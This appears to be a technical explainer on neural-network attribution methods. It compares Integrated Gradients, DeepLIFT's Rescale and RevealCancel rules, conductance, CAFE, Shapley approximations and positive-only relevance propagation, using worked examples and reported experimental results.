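Researchers who score individual neurons must also choose how to treat the later MLP blocks, the layers that contain a transformer's activation functions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced behaviours through MLP neurons and found that about 100 were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) applies RelP to the same kind of task in Pythia models. Its approach underrates neurons that act through later MLP blocks, while the alternative can credit an early neuron and a later one for the same effect. According to the paper, there is "no clear unbiased choice" between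 them. The two approaches shared 42 of their 50 highest-ranked neurons but only 356 of the top 1,024, so the choice matters mainly when drawing up a longer list.

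## The average gradient along a path

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in 2017, keeps the derivative at each activation function, whereas the reference slope and the output-to-input ratio replace it. The method runs ordinary backpropagation at many inputs between the reference and the actual input and averages the gradients. Even if the output is flat at both ends, the average includes gradients from the points in between where the output changes.

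### The formula and its total

The attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ = Δxᵢ · ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ(x₀ + αΔx) dα

The network receives the reference at α = 0 and the actual input at α = 1. At α = 0.3, every feature is 30 per cent of the way from its reference value to its actual value.

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. As before, let φ(α) = S(x₀ + αΔx) be the output along the line. By the chain rule,

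φ′(α) = Σᵢ Δxᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ(x₀ + αΔx)

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 shows that the attributions sum to φ(1) − φ(0), the change in the output. This still holds with ReLU kinks if the line crosses them at separate points.

### What each step costs

Software replaces the integral with a sum over m points:

IGᵢ ≈ Δxᵢ · (1/m) Σₖ ∂S/∂xᵢ(x₀ + (k/m)Δx), for k from 1 to m

Each point takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas DeepLIFT takes two forward passes and one backward pass in total. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5 per cent of the integral, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. They recommend comparing the total of the attributions with the change in output and adding steps if the two don't match. The points are known in advance, so a computer can process many in parallel.

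The result also depends on where in each step the gradient is taken. For S = x², with x going from 0 to 3, the true change is 9. The formula above gives 18 with one step, which is just Gradient × Input, and 9.45 with 20 steps. Taking each gradient in the middle of its step gives exactly 9 with any number of steps. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses midpoints for this reason. They require no extra gradient evaluations, and for smooth functions their error shrinks in proportion to 1/m² instead of 1/m. Where the path crosses a ReLU kink, the gradient jumps within a step, and the error generally shrinks only as 1/m.

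A steep transition requires more sample points along the path. For the earlier sigmoid, whose summed input goes from −10 to 10, five midpoints give an estimated output change of 1.14 and ten give 0.998. The true change is almost exactly 1.

Language model researchers often use far fewer steps than Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients scores the connections between a model's components, and *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) tested it with 2 to 50 steps on three tasks. Two steps gave poor results on one task, but any larger number found circuits of similar quality, so five steps are enough. The paper suggests that a clean and a corrupted prompt are closer together than a photograph and a black image. It also notes that an accurate integral isn't very important here. The five-step scores were poor estimates of the effects of patching, but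 finding a circuit mainly requires putting the connections in the right order.

### One layer of activation functions

The two methods use the same number for a single activation function, by the integral form of the mean value theorem. The same is true for each unit in any network with one layer of activation functions between linear layers. As α goes from 0 to 1, the unit's summed input moves from z₀ to z at a constant speed, so the average of f′ along the path is the unit's reference slope. Because the weights are constant, the two methods also give the same attributions.

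In the saturating network y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂), with both inputs going from 0 to 0.6, the gradient is 1 for the first five sixths of the path and 0 for the rest. Each input gets 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5, as it did under the Rescale rule. DeepLIFT computes the same values from the two end points alone, so the extra passes of Integrated Gradients don't improve the result in such a network.

### Averaging products and multiplying averages

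With a second layer of activation functions, the methods can part. DeepLIFT computes an average derivative at each unit and multiplies these averages along each route through the network. Integrated Gradients multiplies the derivatives at each point of the path and then averages the products. Consider

h = ReLU(x₁ − 1), S = ReLU(x₂ + h − 1)

with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (2, 1). The output goes from 0 to 1. Along the line, h switches on halfway, when x₁ passes 1, and the outer ReLU switches on after two thirds.

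| Part of the path | Derivative of the inner ReLU | Derivative of the outer ReLU | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| From 1/2 to 2/3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| From 2/3 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average over the path | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Reference slopes | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a share of 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 and x₂ a share of 1 × 1/3 = 1/3. DeepLIFT gives each input a share of 1/2, from 2 × 1/4 for x₁ and 1 × 1/2 for x₂.

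The results differ for two reasons. First, the inner ReLU is always on when the outer one is, and multiplying separate averages ignores this overlap. Second, the summed input of the outer ReLU no longer changes at a constant rate. It rises from −1 to −0.5 in the first half of the path and from −0.5 to 1 in the second. The reference slope averages over equal steps in this summed input, whereas Integrated Gradients averages over equal steps along the path.

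Both sets of attributions are complete. Setting any one feature back to 0 lowers the output to 0, so this experiment doesn't favour either set. Ancona and colleagues regard DeepLIFT as a one-step approximation of Integrated Gradients, and in their experiments it was usually a good one. Calling DeepLIFT an approximation means choosing Integrated Gradients as the target.

### When two units are multiplied

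Ancona and colleagues found that the approximation broke down in recurrent networks with gates, units that multiply one signal by another. They illustrate the problem with the function

S = ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂)

Take x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, with a reference of (0, 0). Both factors rise from 0 to 1, so the output also rises from 0 to 1.

The reference slopes of the two ReLUs are 1/2 and 1. If the software uses the ordinary gradient for the multiplication, each factor's multiplier is the value of the other factor, which is 1. The attributions are then 2 × 1/2 × 1 = 1 for x₁ and 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 for x₂. They add up to 2, twice the change in output.

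To see where the excess comes from, call the factors a and b, with reference values a₀ and b₀. The change in their product is

Δ(ab) = b₀Δa + a₀Δb + ΔaΔb

The last term belongs to both factors together. The ordinary gradient at the actual input gives bΔa + aΔb, which counts this term twice. The 2016 DeepLIFT paper by Shrikumar and colleagues contains a rule that divides it equally:

multiplier of a = b₀ + ½Δb, multiplier of b = a₀ + ½Δa

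In the example, both multipliers are 1/2, and each feature gets 0.5.

Integrated Gradients needs no such rule. In the first half of the path the output is constant. In the second half, the factors are 2α − 1 and α, so the attributions are

x₁: 2 · ∫ α dα = 0.75, x₂: 1 · ∫ (2α − 1) dα = 0.25

with both integrals running from 1/2 to 1.

| Method | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
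| Rescale rule, ordinary gradient for the product | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Rescale rule, 2016 product rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |

Integrated Gradients favours x₁ because the second factor has already reached 0.5 when the first begins to rise, so a rise in the first factor always has a larger effect than an equal rise in the second. The product rule uses only the end points, which are the same for both factors. One could object that this timing is an accident of moving both features along a straight line, since the output would be 0 if either feature were absent.

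In a gated unit, the reference slope handles the gate's sigmoid, even when it is saturated, but not the multiplication that follows. Suppose a gate opens from 0.1 to 0.9 while the signal it controls goes from 0 to 5. The product rises by 4.5, but the ordinary gradient assigns 4 to the gate and 4.5 to the signal, for a total of 8.5. The 2016 rule assigns 2 and 2.5, which total 4.5. If the gate stays at 0.9 in both runs, the ordinary gradient is correct, so the error arises only when the gate's value changes between runs. The half-rule of layer-wise relevance propagation agrees with the 2016 rule when both reference values are zero.

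### Hidden units

Dividing the output among hidden units takes one more step. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define the conductance of a hidden unit yⱼ as the part of Integrated Gradients that flows through it:

Cⱼ = Σᵢ Δxᵢ · ∫₀¹ (∂S/∂yⱼ) · (∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ) dα

The conductances of any single layer add up to the change in output, provided that no connection skips the layer. But computing them requires the derivative of each unit with respect to every input feature, and the TensorFlow implementation was so slow that Dhamdhere and colleagues tested it on only 100 photographs. For each photograph, they switched off the ten filters, or pattern detectors, with the highest conductance, one at a time. The drop in the score had a correlation of 0.79 with conductance and 0.92 with activation times gradient, though they warn that switching off one filter at a time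 favours the latter. Removing filters in order of conductance changed the network's prediction after 3.7 filters on average.

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, removed the sum over features. By the chain rule, the terms Δxᵢ · ∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ add up to the speed at which yⱼ changes along the path, so

Cⱼ = ∫₀¹ (∂S/∂yⱼ) · (dyⱼ/dα) dα

At each step, the software now only multiplies the gradient at the unit by the unit's change since the previous step. On a classifier of handwritten digits, this method took 564 seconds with 10 steps and 1,083 seconds with 100, compared with 14 seconds for DeepLIFT's Rescale rule. When predicting the effect of resetting a tenth of a layer's neurons, the two methods had average errors less than 1 per cent apart.

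The path in a hidden layer is usually curved, even though the features move in a straight line, so it is important to multiply the gradient at each point by the individual step taken there. In the two-layer example above, h has a conductance of 2/3 and x₂ accounts for the remaining 1/3. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients instead multiplies the average gradient by a component's total change. This gives 1/3 for each, which adds up to only 2/3 of the change in output.

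*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that search for circuits, distinguishes two versions of this technique. One interpolates between the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens, and the network computes everything else from them. The other interpolates between the activations of each layer, so the path through the layer is straight and the total change is the right factor. This second version gives h and x₂ 1/2 each, but it needs a separate set of passes for every layer.

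Both versions move many components at once. Zhang and Wang also use a version that moves one attention head from its clean to its corrupted value while everything else keeps its clean value. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the result equals the effect of patching that head, apart from the error of the sum. This takes m forward and backward passes per head, more than patching itself, and is mainly useful for checking faster estimates. Moving everything together takes only m passes in total, but it divides the joint effect among the components instead of measuring the effect of each one alone. In the saturating network with both inputs at 1, moving them together gives each a share of 0.5, while moving either one alone gives 0.

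### Inputs the model never sees

One weakness of the method that Sarpong and Commey list is that the straight path may leave the data manifold, the part of the input space where real data lie. The midpoint between a black image and a photograph is just a darker photograph, which a classifier might well recognise. But if the path runs between the embeddings of "Barcelona" and "Beijing", its midpoint is a vector that stands for no word, and nothing in the model's training ensures a sensible output there.

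This objection applies less to DeepLIFT, which runs the network only on the input and the reference. It also applies less to Integrated Gradients than to methods that take some features from the input and others from the reference. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that such combinations can differ greatly from anything in the training data. They also defend using the all-zero embedding as a reference, although it isn't a valid input, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors.

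*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews several attempts at more realistic paths. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it. Enhanced and Manifold Integrated Gradients follow a path through the internal space of a generative model, so that every intermediate point resembles real data. The attributions then also depend on the generative model, and it may be hard to tell whether an odd result comes from that model or from the network being explained.

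### Saturated stretches of the path

Integrated Gradients was supposed to escape saturation by including the part of the path where the output changes. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, checked whether that part dominates the average. They divided the path at the point where the output had made 90 per cent of its total change, and computed the attributions for each part separately. For 2,500 photographs, the averages were:

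| Network | Share of the path before the division | Size of the later attributions relative to the earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.48 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.77 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.73 |

The later attributions add up to only 10 per cent of the change in output, but individually they are larger, because positive and negative ones cancel. If one pixel contributes 5 and another −5, both attributions change considerably but the output doesn't change.

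Keeping only the earlier part of the path gave better rankings in a test that removes pixels in order of attribution. For Inception-v3, the gap between removing the top pixels first and removing the bottom pixels first was 0.284 for the earlier part, 0.249 for the whole path and 0.157 for the later part. Attributions from the earlier part were also less sensitive to small changes in the image. Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting the output along the path before trusting the average, and comparing the full attributions with the truncated ones.

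However, discarding the rest of the path can remove real contributions, since contributions that oppose each other can leave the total flat without being noise. Truncation also keeps the faintest versions of the photograph and drops the ones that most resemble it, which strengthens the objection about unfamiliar inputs.

Walker, Jha and colleagues (*Integrated Decision Gradients*, 2023) replace the cut-off with a weight. They multiply each gradient by φ′(α), the rate at which the output is changing, so stretches of the path where the output is flat contribute nothing. They also place more of the steps where the output changes fastest, and report that 50 steps placed this way match 600 evenly spaced ones. They state that the method keeps the axioms of Integrated Gradients under the same assumptions, but their weights change the total attribution. For S = 2x, with x going from 0 to 1, φ′(α)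 is 2 everywhere and x gets 1 × 2 × 2 = 4, although the output rises by only 2.

A method from November 2026 keeps the total. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, take the change in output at each step and divide it among the features by the weights

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

where gᵢ is the gradient for feature i and τ controls how evenly the weights spread. The weights add up to 1, so the attributions add up to the change in output. Compared with the next-best method, Myana and colleagues report attributions about 47 times more stable and 24 per cent better at locating objects. On tests of whether the ranking matches the network's behaviour, the average lead was only 0.44 per cent.

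Some of the stability comes from discarding information, because the weights are always positive. For S = 3x₁ − 2x₂, with both features going from 0 to 1 and the paper's usual τ of 3, x₁ gets a weight of 0.84 and x₂ gets 0.16, even though x₂ lowers the output. A feature with no effect on the output also gets a positive weight, because exp(0) is 1.

### Choosing another path

Integrated Gradients also works along a curve γ(α) from the reference to the input:

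attribution of i = ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ(γ(α)) · γᵢ′(α) dα

The attributions still add up to the change in output, by the fundamental theorem for line integrals. But how that change is divided among the inputs depends on the curve, as in the earlier example of the product x₁x₂.

Guided Integrated Gradients uses this freedom to reduce noise. At each step it moves the features whose gradients are currently smallest. According to *FRInGe* (2026), this helps the path avoid sharply curved and saturated regions. Myana and colleagues object that large gradients may carry information as well as noise. The method also builds its path one step at a time, so it can't process all the points in parallel. Sarpong and Commey write that it still satisfies completeness but not symmetry, the requirement that interchangeable features with equal values receive equal credit.

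*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) points out that completeness also guarantees less if a feature's value can reverse direction along the path. Take S = x₁x₂ with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (0, 1). Let the path raise x₁ to 1, then raise x₂ to 1, then lower x₁ to 0 again. The attributions are −1 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. Their total is correct, but x₁ gets a nonzero attribution even though its value is the same in the input as in the reference.

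For language models, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, replace the straight path of edge attribution patching with one that follows the model's own gradients. On one connection in GPT-2, they found that the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the straight path. Their method:

1. starts at the clean activation;
2. measures the squared distance between the model's current output and its output with the corrupted activation;
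3. moves the activation one unit of length in the direction that reduces this distance fastest;
4. repeats this for a fixed number of steps, and averages the gradient of the score over the points it has visited;
5. multiplies the average by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations.

On six tasks and three sizes of GPT-2, the resulting circuits reproduced the full model's behaviour better than circuits found by earlier gradient methods, by up to 17.7 per cent on a single dataset.

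This is evidence for a better ranking of connections, but the scores no longer have the justification of a path integral. Step 5 uses the straight-line difference, whereas the theorem requires the steps the path took. The path also need not reach the corrupted activation, since the procedure aims only to match the output there. And because the procedure favors steep directions, the path's average gradient may be larger than the actual gradient between the two prompts. This may not matter for finding a circuit, but the scores shouldn't serve as shares of the change in output.

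### When the gradient is zero all the way

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, give an example where the whole path is flat:

S = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2)

The reference is (−1, −1) and the input is (0, 0). The ReLU is off along the whole path between them, so Integrated Gradients assigns 0 to both features. But raising x₁ to 2.1 would turn the ReLU on. Pramanik and colleagues conclude that the method can miss influence in flat regions.

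The output is 0 along the whole path, so 0 is the correct attribution for the change in output. Integrated Gradients doesn't measure how a feature could affect the output beyond the path.

HETA is an alternative to the path integral for language models. It scores each earlier token by adding two quantities and multiplying the sum by a measure of how much information attention carries from that token to the prediction. The first quantity uses second derivatives to estimate the curvature of the prediction's log-probability. The second measures how far the predicted distribution moves when the token is masked. Neither would help in the ReLU example, because the second derivative is also 0 in the flat region and setting a feature back to its reference value leaves the output at 0. Curvature does help at a point like the bottom of x², where the first derivative is 0 but the second is not.

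In Pramanik and colleagues' tests, HETA scored far above Integrated Gradients. One test used paragraphs in which only the second part contained the answer to a question, and scored each method by subtracting its attribution on the first part from its attribution on the second. Across four models, HETA scored between 4.25 and 5.10, and Integrated Gradients between −0.41 and −0.28. These values are hard to interpret because the paper defines the score on attributions that add up to 1. HETA's attributions are never negative, so its score should not exceed 1. Two other tests measure how predictions shift when inputs are perturbed, which is close to what HETA's masking term already computes. HETA also takes more time and memory, particularly on long texts, and its attributions don't show whether a token supports or opposes a prediction.

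A function can also be flat along a path with respect to one feature but not another. *IG2* (2024) uses max(x₁, x₂) as an example. On a straight line from (0, 0), the feature that is larger at the end is larger throughout, so it gets all the credit. Moving the endpoint from (1, 1.001) to (1.001, 1) therefore shifts all the credit from x₂ to x₁. The Rescale rule has the same jump when applied to the equivalent form x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). *IG2* changes both the path and the reference so that the smaller feature gets a share of the credit.

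Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3). Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to x₁. A method from cooperative game theory, which changes the features one at a time and averages over both orders, gives each feature 1/2. They consider the preference for either result somewhat subjective. Near this point, x₁ alone determines the output, but the output would be 0 if x₂ were 0.

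## Separate multipliers for positive and negative contributions

The function min(i₁, i₂) shows a weakness in the reference slope. A ReLU network can compute it as

min(i₁, i₂) = i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂)

When i₁ = 3 and i₂ = 2, with a reference of (0, 0), the ReLU's summed input goes from 0 to 1, so the reference slope is 1 and the two inputs contribute 3 and −2 to the ReLU's output. The network subtracts that output from i₁, which gives i₁ an attribution of 3 − 3 = 0 and i₂ an attribution of 2. Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients give the same result. But setting either input to 0 lowers the network's output from 2 to 0, so an attribution of 0 for i₁ is hard to defend. Shrikumar and colleagues trace the problem to a dependency inside the ReLU. If i₁ were 0, i₂ would not affect the ReLU's output, because i₂ only cancels what i₁ has contributed.

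A single multiplier can't show this, because it depends only on the net change in z and not on how much went up and how much went down. Complete cancellation is worse. Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, imagine a unit that estimates the risk of a heart attack:

y = ReLU(0.9x₁ − x₂)

Here x₁ = 1 means the patient has chest pain, and x₂ = 1 means the pain gets worse with breathing, which makes a heart problem less likely. With both symptoms, the summed input is −0.1 and the output is 0, the same as with neither. The Rescale rule therefore assigns both symptoms an importance of 0, even though x₂ reduced the warning from 0.9 to 0.

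### RevealCancel and the Shapley value

DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule gives the positive and the negative contributions to z separate multipliers, using an idea from cooperative game theory. The Shapley value divides a team's earnings among its members. Let the members join one at a time, record how much each adds on joining, and average over all possible orders. For m players,

φᵢ = (1/m!) · Σ over orders of [v(players before i, plus i) − v(players before i)]

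where v is what a group of players earns. In an attribution, a feature joins when it changes from its reference value to its actual value, and v is the output. The Shapley values always add up to the total change, because the gains along each order do.

Calculating them exactly for every input of a unit is usually impractical. A unit with 100 inputs has about 10³⁰ possible groups. RevealCancel therefore uses only two players, Δz⁺, the sum of all positive contributions to z, and Δz⁻, the sum of all negative ones. Two players can join in only two orders, so

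Δy⁺ = ½[f(z₀ + Δz⁺) − f(z₀)] + ½[f(z) − f(z₀ + Δz⁻)]

Δy⁻ = ½[f(z₀ + Δz⁻) − f(z₀)] + ½[f(z) − f(z₀ + Δz⁺)]

For the ReLU in the min example, Δz⁺ = 3 and Δz⁻ = −2:

| Order | Change from the positive part | Change from the negative part |
|---|---|---|
| Positive part first | 3 | −2 |
| Negative part first | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | −1 |

The multipliers are 2/3 for positive contributions and −1/−2 = 1/2 for negative ones. Subtracting the ReLU's output from i₁ now gives i₁ a contribution of 3 − 2 = 1 and i₂ a contribution of 1. In the heart attack unit, x₁ gets 0.45 and x₂ gets −0.45.

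Those two numbers add up to 0, so the unit's output hasn't changed. A later layer could satisfy completeness by giving the unit a multiplier of 0, but then no importance would reach the symptoms. DeepLIFT avoids this by assigning half the weight to the next unit's positive part and half to its negative part.

Within each group, RevealCancel divides the credit in proportion to the contributions. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) describes this as computing exact Shapley values for two groups and passing them on linearly, which takes more computation than the Rescale rule, which does the same with one group. In Deng and colleagues' Taylor analysis, RevealCancel splits the interaction between the two groups evenly before dividing anything within them, while the Rescale rule does not separate the groups. The two rules give identical results for a quadratic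 f and differ only where the curvature of f changes, as it does at the kink of a ReLU.

### When cancelled contributions are noise

Shrikumar and colleagues prefer the Rescale rule when input below a ReLU's threshold is only noise. Suppose a ReLU has a bias of −10 and receives contributions of 12 and −5, so that z = −3 and the output is 0, the same as at the reference. The Rescale rule gives both contributions 0, whereas RevealCancel gives them 1 and −1 because the positive contribution alone would have raised the output to 2. A unit that detects a DNA motif constantly receives partial matches, and crediting them would clutter the attribution map. For their DNA model, they therefore favoured the Rescale rule in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected one.

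A cancelled contribution can count as evidence or as noise, depending on what the unit does, and neither rule provides a way to tell which from the numbers.

### CAFE: an adjustable share of the cancelled effects

Dejl and colleagues object that RevealCancel still understates cancellation. In the heart attack unit, x₂ removes an output of 0.9 but gets only −0.45. Their method, Conflict-Aware Feature-wise Explanations (CAFE), gives each feature a positive score and a negative score, and a constant c between 0 and 1 sets how much of the cancelled effects to include. The software:

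1. starts with each feature's change from the reference, and keeps positive and negative changes apart;
2. multiplies these scores by the weights at each linear layer, switching a score to the other sign where the weight is negative, and adds the biases as contributions of their own;
3. makes two estimates at each activation function of how much the positive and negative scores affect the output. The linear flow uses the slope between reference and input. The peak flow also counts what each part would have done without the other;
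4. mixes the two estimates into a multiplier;
5. treats the multipliers as constants, runs ordinary backpropagation for each sign, and multiplies by the feature's change.

The multiplier in step 4 is

((1 − c) · linear flow + c · peak flow) / incoming score

Each activation function has four multipliers, because positive and negative inputs can each raise or lower the output. In the heart attack unit, the linear flows are 0 and the peak flows are 0.9 and −0.9. With c = 0.5, CAFE assigns the symptoms scores of 0.45 and −0.45, the same as RevealCancel.

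The two methods no longer agree once the ReLU switches on. In the earlier example y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) with x₁ = 5, the attributions under the Rescale rule jumped as x₂ passed −5:

| Rule | Attributions at x₂ = −5.01 | Attributions at x₂ = −4.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale | 0 and 0 | 5 and −4.99 |
| RevealCancel | 2.5 and −2.5 | 2.505 and −2.495 |
| CAFE, c = 0.5 | 2.5 and −2.5 | 5 and −4.99 |
| CAFE, c = 1 | 5 and −5 | 5 and −4.99 |

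RevealCancel removes the jump, but CAFE removes it only with c = 1. When this ReLU is on, CAFE passes on both contributions in full, whatever the value of c. For the same reason, its combined scores for min(3, 2), positive minus negative, are 0 for i₁ and 2 for i₂ at every c, the same as the Rescale rule's. The separate scores are more informative because they give i₁ positive and negative effects of 3 each, and i₂ a positive effect of 2.

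CAFE also limits the linear flow to the size of the peak flow. Dejl and colleagues show why with a GELU unit whose two inputs push strongly in opposite directions. The unit's reference output is −0.16, and GELU approaches 0 for very negative inputs, so the input that pushes downwards can raise the output by at most 0.16. The Rescale rule assigns that input a contribution of 5.77, while CAFE with c = 0 assigns it 0.16.

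### The XNOR example

XNOR returns 1 if two binary inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. A network that fits Dejl and colleagues' description is

y = 1 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

At (1, 1), the inputs cancel in both ReLUs, and the output of 1 comes from the bias. All gradient-based methods give both inputs a score of 0. RevealCancel does too, because x₁ gets −0.5 through one ReLU and 0.5 through the other. With c = 1, CAFE gives each input a positive score of 1 and a negative score of 1, and gives the bias a positive score of 1.

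Exact Shapley values would also be 0 here, so RevealCancel's approximation doesn't cause the zeros. Starting from (0, 0), where y = 1, whichever input changes to 1 first lowers the output by 1, and the other then raises it by 1, so each input's contribution averages 0 over the two orders. A single score per feature can't distinguish an input that has no effect from one whose positive and negative contributions cancel. CAFE's combined score for each input is also 0.

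### How CAFE performed

Dejl and colleagues tested CAFE on seven tabular datasets, mostly by measuring infidelity, the error in predicting how the output changes when the inputs change by a large amount. In ordinary fully connected networks, CAFE with c = 0.5 matched or beat every method of similar speed. On data about home equity loans, its infidelity was 11.89, compared with 13.81 for both the Rescale rule and Integrated Gradients, and 12.39 for a sampling method that estimates Shapley values and takes more than ten times as long as CAFE. The advantage was often much smaller, and on a German credit dataset CAFE and the Rescale rule both scored 0.024. In transformers for tabular data, CAFE beat the other fast methods on five of the seven datasets.

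This comparison didn't include RevealCancel, the closest alternative and a simpler way of separating the signs, so it shows a benefit only over single multipliers. Setting c = 1 worked best on synthetic data with built-in conflicts, but it did worse than c = 0.5 on real data, possibly because real conflicts are more complex and produce noisier scores.

Dejl and colleagues also estimate that 49 per cent of neurons in the fully connected networks and 30 per cent in the transformers take part in a conflict. They count inactive neurons with nonzero inputs, so these figures may include neurons whose inputs all make negative contributions and therefore don't cancel.

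CAFE can also report effects that could never occur. The network ReLU(−ReLU(1 − x)) always returns 0, but at x = 1 with c = 1, CAFE assigns a score of 1 to x and a score of −1 to the bias. It identifies cancelled effects one unit at a time, without accounting for the next unit, which would have blocked them.

### Approximating the Shapley value of every input

Li and Cui (2019), in *Shapley Interpretation and Activation in Neural Networks*, tried to give every input of a ReLU its own Shapley value without grouping by sign. When inputs join in a random order, the sum so far varies roughly like a normal variable, so they estimate the chance that the ReLU is on:

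αₖ ≈ Φ((μ + b)/σ) · (wₖxₖ + b/n)

Here Φ is the normal distribution function, n is the number of inputs, μ is half the sum of the contributions, and σ² is a sixth of the sum of their squares plus a twelfth of the square of their sum.

In their worked example, the inputs contribute −1, 4 and −3, and the bias is −1. The ReLU is off with all three inputs, but it would be on with the second input alone or with the first two. The table compares the exact values with three approximations.

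| Method | First input | Second input | Third input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | −0.167 | 1.333 | −1.167 | 0 |
| RevealCancel | −0.375 | 1.5 | −1.125 | 0 |
| Normal approximation | −0.421 | 1.157 | −1.052 | −0.316 |
| Rescale | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A normal approximation is bound to be rough with only three inputs. RevealCancel is closer on the first and third inputs and on the total.

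The approach loses most of its value when Li and Cui extend it to a whole network. To pass relevance back, they divide each αₖ by the sum of all the α's. The factor Φ is the same for every input, so it cancels, and each input's share is

(wₖxₖ + b/n) / (Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b)

This is the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation with the bias divided equally among the inputs. Φ was the only part of the formula that depended on the ReLU. Without it, the method again gives 0 and 2 for min(3, 2). Li and Cui call the result a crude approximation for deep networks because it assumes that neurons activate independently. If two successive neurons can never be active together, no relevance should pass through both, but the formula can still pass relevance along that path.

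### Rules that discard one sign

Deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation both discard negative importance at every ReLU. They differ only where the ReLU was off in the forward pass. Guided backpropagation stops positive importance there too, as the ordinary gradient does, while deconvolutional networks pass it on.

| Summed input of the ReLU | Importance arriving | Ordinary gradient | Deconvolutional network | Guided backpropagation |
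|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As Shrikumar and colleagues note, both methods can therefore miss features that count against an output.

Layer-wise relevance propagation has a related family of rules, the αβ-rules, which discard or reduce negative contributions in the linear layers instead. Unit j passes its relevance Rⱼ to input i as

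R(i←j) = (α · pᵢ/Σp − β · nᵢ/Σn) · Rⱼ, with α − β = 1

where pᵢ is the contribution wⱼᵢxᵢ if it is positive and nᵢ is its size if it is negative. The other value is 0. Relevance passes through the ReLU itself unchanged. If two inputs contribute 6 and −2 and the relevance is 2, the choice α = 2 and β = 1 gives them 4 and −2. The choice α = 1 and β = 0 gives all 2 to the positive input. This positive-only rule, also known as the z⁺-rule, conserves relevance and tends to produce clean maps.

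For min(3, 2), all three methods keep only the direct route from i₁ and give i₂ no credit. The gradient instead credits only i₂, because a slight change in i₁ would not affect the output.

### Why positive-only rules lose the later layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (*When Explanations Lie*, 2020) found a more serious problem with positive-only rules. In a deep network, the maps these rules produce barely depend on the last layers, including the classification layer.

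Under the z⁺-rule, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Suppose every layer has two units, A and B. A passes 80 per cent of its relevance to A in the layer below and 20 per cent to B, while B passes 30 per cent to A and 70 per cent to B. The table shows the relevance at each layer for two classes, one whose relevance starts entirely at A and one whose relevance starts entirely at B.

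| Layers passed | Share at A, starting from A | Share at A, starting from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.700 | 0.450 |
| 5 | 0.613 | 0.581 |
| 10 | 0.600 | 0.599 |

After ten layers, the explanations of two opposite classes are practically the same.

Sixt and colleagues prove this for an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices that converges to a limit, provided that the limit has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. The product then approaches a matrix of rank 1, C = cγᵀ, where c and γ are fixed vectors. For any starting relevance v, Cv = c · (γᵀv). Because γᵀv is a single number, the later layers can change the size of the map but not its pattern. Geometrically, the columns of a non-negative matrix span a cone, and each further multiplication produces positive mixtures of those columns, which lie inside the cone. The cone therefore shrinks towards a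 line, although negative entries can move vectors out of it.

No real network is endless, so experiments have to show how close the maps come to this limit. Sixt and colleagues used 200 images and three image classifiers, including VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and ran three tests:

- They explained the correct class and a random class for the same image. The affected methods returned almost identical maps, with a structural similarity close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. In one example, the positive-only maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly indistinguishable.
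- They replaced the network's weights with random ones, starting from the last layer. The maps of the affected methods stayed similar even when the randomization reached the convolutional layers.
- They sent pairs of random relevance vectors backwards and measured the angle between them. Under the z⁺-rule, the median cosine similarity exceeded 0.999999 even in a network of six layers.

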